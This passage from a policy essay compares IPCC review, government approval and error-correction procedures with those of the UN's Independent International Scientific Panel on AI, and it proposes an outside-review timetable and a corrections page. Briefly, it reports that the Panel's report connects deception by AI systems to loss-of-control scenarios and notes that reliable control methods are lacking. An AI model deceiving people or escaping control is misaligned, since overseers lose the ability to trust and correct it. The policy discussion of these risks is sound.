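At an IPCC approval session, delegates see each sentence of the summary on a screen and can propose changes. The authors attend and can reject wording that the chapters don't support. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence until the others change or drop it, which makes it much easier for governments to remove a true statement than to insert a false one.

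In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards to the volume's leaders that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject, including nearly all the examples and explanations. In some cases only one or two countries had objected. Governments also removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Stavins didn't blame the delegates personally. Many of them also negotiated climate treaties, and they would not accept any sentence that could weaken their country's position in those negotiations. The full chapters kept the material, but far fewer people read them.

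Defenders of approval usually argue that it binds governments to the result. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that her own officials accepted word by word. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming provides evidence on both sides. Governments approved its summary that October, but two months later, at the Katowice climate conference, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. In 2021, however, governments meeting in Glasgow wrote one of its main numbers, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, into their joint decision.

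Approval made the number hard to dispute, although nobody can show that the number would have been left out at Glasgow otherwise. Approval didn't oblige anyone to make the cut or to speak well of the report.

### Review at the AI bodies

The AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has no approval stage. Government-nominated advisers, civil-society groups and companies comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to change. According to a UK government notice on the report's procedures, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and can record dissenting views if they can't reach consensus. The notice lists openness and transparency among the aims but doesn't mention publishing the comments.

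The UN Panel began with much less guidance. Governments negotiated its founding resolution for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. But they couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Panel has no plenary of governments to write its rules of procedure, so its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them on behalf of 40 people, most of whom don't know how the UN works and who meet mostly online.

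Governments had seen another design in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which proposed an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

By June 2026 the members had devised some of their own working methods, which Bengio described to the General Assembly, according to UN Transcripts. Each of the seven working groups has a volunteer facilitator, who keeps it on schedule but has no extra say over the text. All members meet weekly. An "agile" group with at least one volunteer from each working group makes urgent editorial decisions, and any member can attend its meetings.

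The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's account of how it wrote the Preliminary Report lists a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, but no outside review. The Panel presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts later. Governments could question the co-chairs at the June briefing but hadn't yet received the report. Each country had three minutes to speak before the microphone cut out.

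The Panel's thematic briefs get even lighter scrutiny. The first was labelled "advance unedited version", which in UN usage means that UN editors haven't finished with the text. Readers can't tell from the label whether an outside expert has checked the science. UNIN, the UN's innovation network, also didn't mention a review in its library entry for the November brief on AI capacity, though such a short entry might well leave that out.

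Scientists still have to compromise when governments are excluded. Maria Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Millennium Project (2026) quotes Bengio describing one such negotiation before the report came out. He said most members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and resisted anything more hypothetical. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

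The published text went somewhat further than he had expected. It connects deception to "loss-of-control scenarios" and warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Less than three months later, the Panel devoted its first brief to the subject. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel now gives such risks too much attention, while Bengio evidently feared that it would give them too little. The Panel hasn't published the drafts or the objections, so outsiders can't judge who was right about the drafting. This is a practical consequence of what Tucker and colleagues call its "structural opacity".

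Line-by-line approval by governments would be a poor remedy. Under a consensus rule, the United States and China, where most notable AI models originate, could each delete sentences about their own companies. Approval also wouldn't bind a government that rejects the whole process.

The Panel could let governments comment in writing, publish their requests, and decide for itself what to change. Governments could then commit themselves separately at the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 where the Panel must present its findings. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead governments towards "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a UN review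 that September. If governments included one of the Panel's findings in those understandings, they would be endorsing it without having edited it. The drawback is that they could also ignore the report.

### Speed and scrutiny

The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment and IPBES takes about three, which allows time for several drafts. Review and approval of the IPCC's 2021 physical science volume alone lasted from April 2019 to August 2021. The UN Panel had three months for its first report and has to publish every year.

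Even that is slow for some of its evidence. In the Preliminary Report, the Panel gives 88% as the leading score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, up from 19% in January 2025. Within about two months of publication, models had reached 94%, halving the share of problems that the best model failed, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Panel's chart also leaves out the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A minister who reads the chart in 2027 will think models still have some room to improve on the test, when it can hardly distinguish the best ones any more.

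A longer review would leave the report more out of date. The IPCC stopped accepting new literature for its 2021 volume six months before governments approved it. After six months at the doubling rate that the AI Panel cites for software tasks, AI systems could finish tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

But the Panel's report is also far shorter than the IPCC's. It has 46 pages before the references, while the IPCC's 2021 volume has about 2,400 and drew some 32 comments a page. At that rate, the Panel would receive about 1,500 comments, or about 37 for each of its 40 members. If each comment took ten minutes to answer, each member would need roughly six hours. The Panel therefore has time for a proper outside review, even with the May deadline.

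| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2027 | Outside experts get the first draft and three weeks to comment |
| February | The authors answer each comment and revise |
| Early March | Experts, governments and companies get the second draft together, again for three weeks |
| April | The authors reply, review editors check the replies, and the authors update fast-moving figures |
| 3 May | The Panel publishes the report with the comments and replies |

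The review editors should come from outside the Panel, because members who have negotiated a text for months would be judging their own compromise. The April update should cover only figures whose source and method the reviewers have already seen. A new benchmark score can be added with its date, but a new claim about what the score means should wait for a brief.

Briefs need a shorter version of the same routine. Three or four outside experts could read each brief within a week, and the Panel could name them on the first page. If an emergency left no time for that, the Panel could write "no outside expert has reviewed this brief", which is more informative than "unedited".

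### Living reviews

Another way to keep up is the living review, in which medical researchers search for new studies at fixed intervals, often monthly, and revise their conclusions when the evidence warrants it. Cochrane recommends the method only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to appear. Many questions about AI meet all three conditions.

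The World Health Organization used a living guideline for Covid-19 treatments. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization. The first advice wasn't a mistake, because the later results didn't exist yet.

Such a review needs a fixed search and people assigned to repeat it on schedule. It also needs a rule for when to change a conclusion, because frequent checking otherwise creates false alarms. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and reviewers apply the usual 5% test of significance to all the accumulated data after each of five equal batches. The chance that at least one of the five tests shows an effect is about 14%, not 5%. Readers need numbered versions so that two negotiators who quote different figures can find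 out why. The reviewers also need a rule for when to stop updating, or readers will assume that an outdated page is still being maintained.

The AI bodies have adopted parts of this. The AI Safety Report had two short updates in the autumn of 2025, between full editions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to update its work through the year. It says on the web page for its first brief that it will post new versions at the same link and list the earlier ones. That covers the version numbers, but not the search or the rule for changing a finding.

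Continuously updating the whole report would be unwise, because its authors are unpaid volunteers and the Preliminary Report credits only three people with editing and drafting support. They could instead keep one page of perhaps a dozen fast-changing figures up to date, such as benchmark scores and numbers of users. For a few major findings, they could also state in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Another six points on FrontierMath shouldn't alter any conclusion about biological weapons, but a new laboratory trial with current models should prompt the authors to revisit those conclusions.

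### Correcting errors

After the glacier affair the IPCC had to work out how to handle mistakes in finished reports, and in 2011 it adopted a formal procedure. In outline:

1. Anyone can report a possible error to the secretariat, which passes it to the leaders of the working group responsible.
2. They decide whether it counts as an error, meaning something the authors could have avoided with the information they had. New research doesn't count, and neither does a difference of opinion.
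3. If it may be an error, they ask the people responsible for the chapter to investigate.
4. If those people confirm it, the IPCC publishes a correction beside the report. An executive committee oversees the response.

In November 2013, the IPCC corrected an error in the summary of that year's physical science volume. Governments had approved the summary line by line about six weeks earlier without catching it. The summary had put humanity's carbon dioxide emissions since the late 19th century at 531 billion tonnes of carbon, but the correct figure was 515 billion. The difference equalled about a year and a half of emissions at the time, which mattered to anyone working out how much more the world could emit before passing 2°C. The correction caused little fuss, which is probably the best argument for setting up a correction procedure in advance.

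The United Nations answers dozens of questions about the Panel in its FAQ, but none about reporting a mistake. In its September press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a general email address among the media contacts. The Panel should open a corrections page and keep avoidable errors separate from figures that events have overtaken. The first entries could come from the Preliminary Report:

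| Passage | Kind of change | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary: over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945 | Correction | The figure is roughly 60%, applies to the United States and compares 2018 with 1940 |
| Leading FrontierMath score of 88% | Update | Models had reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Benchmark chart: one heading ends in April 2026, the other in May | Correction | The Panel gives the right month |
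| Chapter on governance: refers readers to section 2.2 for the problems of measuring AI | Correction | The discussion is in section 2.1 |

Each entry needs a date and a note on whether the change affects a main finding. None of these changes affects one. The Panel should also correct every language version at once.

The Panel can prevent some errors by choosing reviewers who know the places it writes about. An open call in English will mostly reach people at well-funded universities. For each finding about a country or region, the Panel should invite at least one reviewer who works there, and translate the passage if necessary. An Indian eye doctor might have questioned the Thai study cited for screening in India, and a Danish labour economist could have checked the comparison with young American workers.

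Publishing the review comments would let outsiders check whether the authors had considered them. It would also expose lobbying if each comment named the reviewer's employer. A large company can send hundreds of comments where a patients' group sends three, so the authors should respond to the arguments regardless of how many comments make them. If the Panel must withhold part of a comment for security reasons, it should still publish who sent it and what the authors decided.
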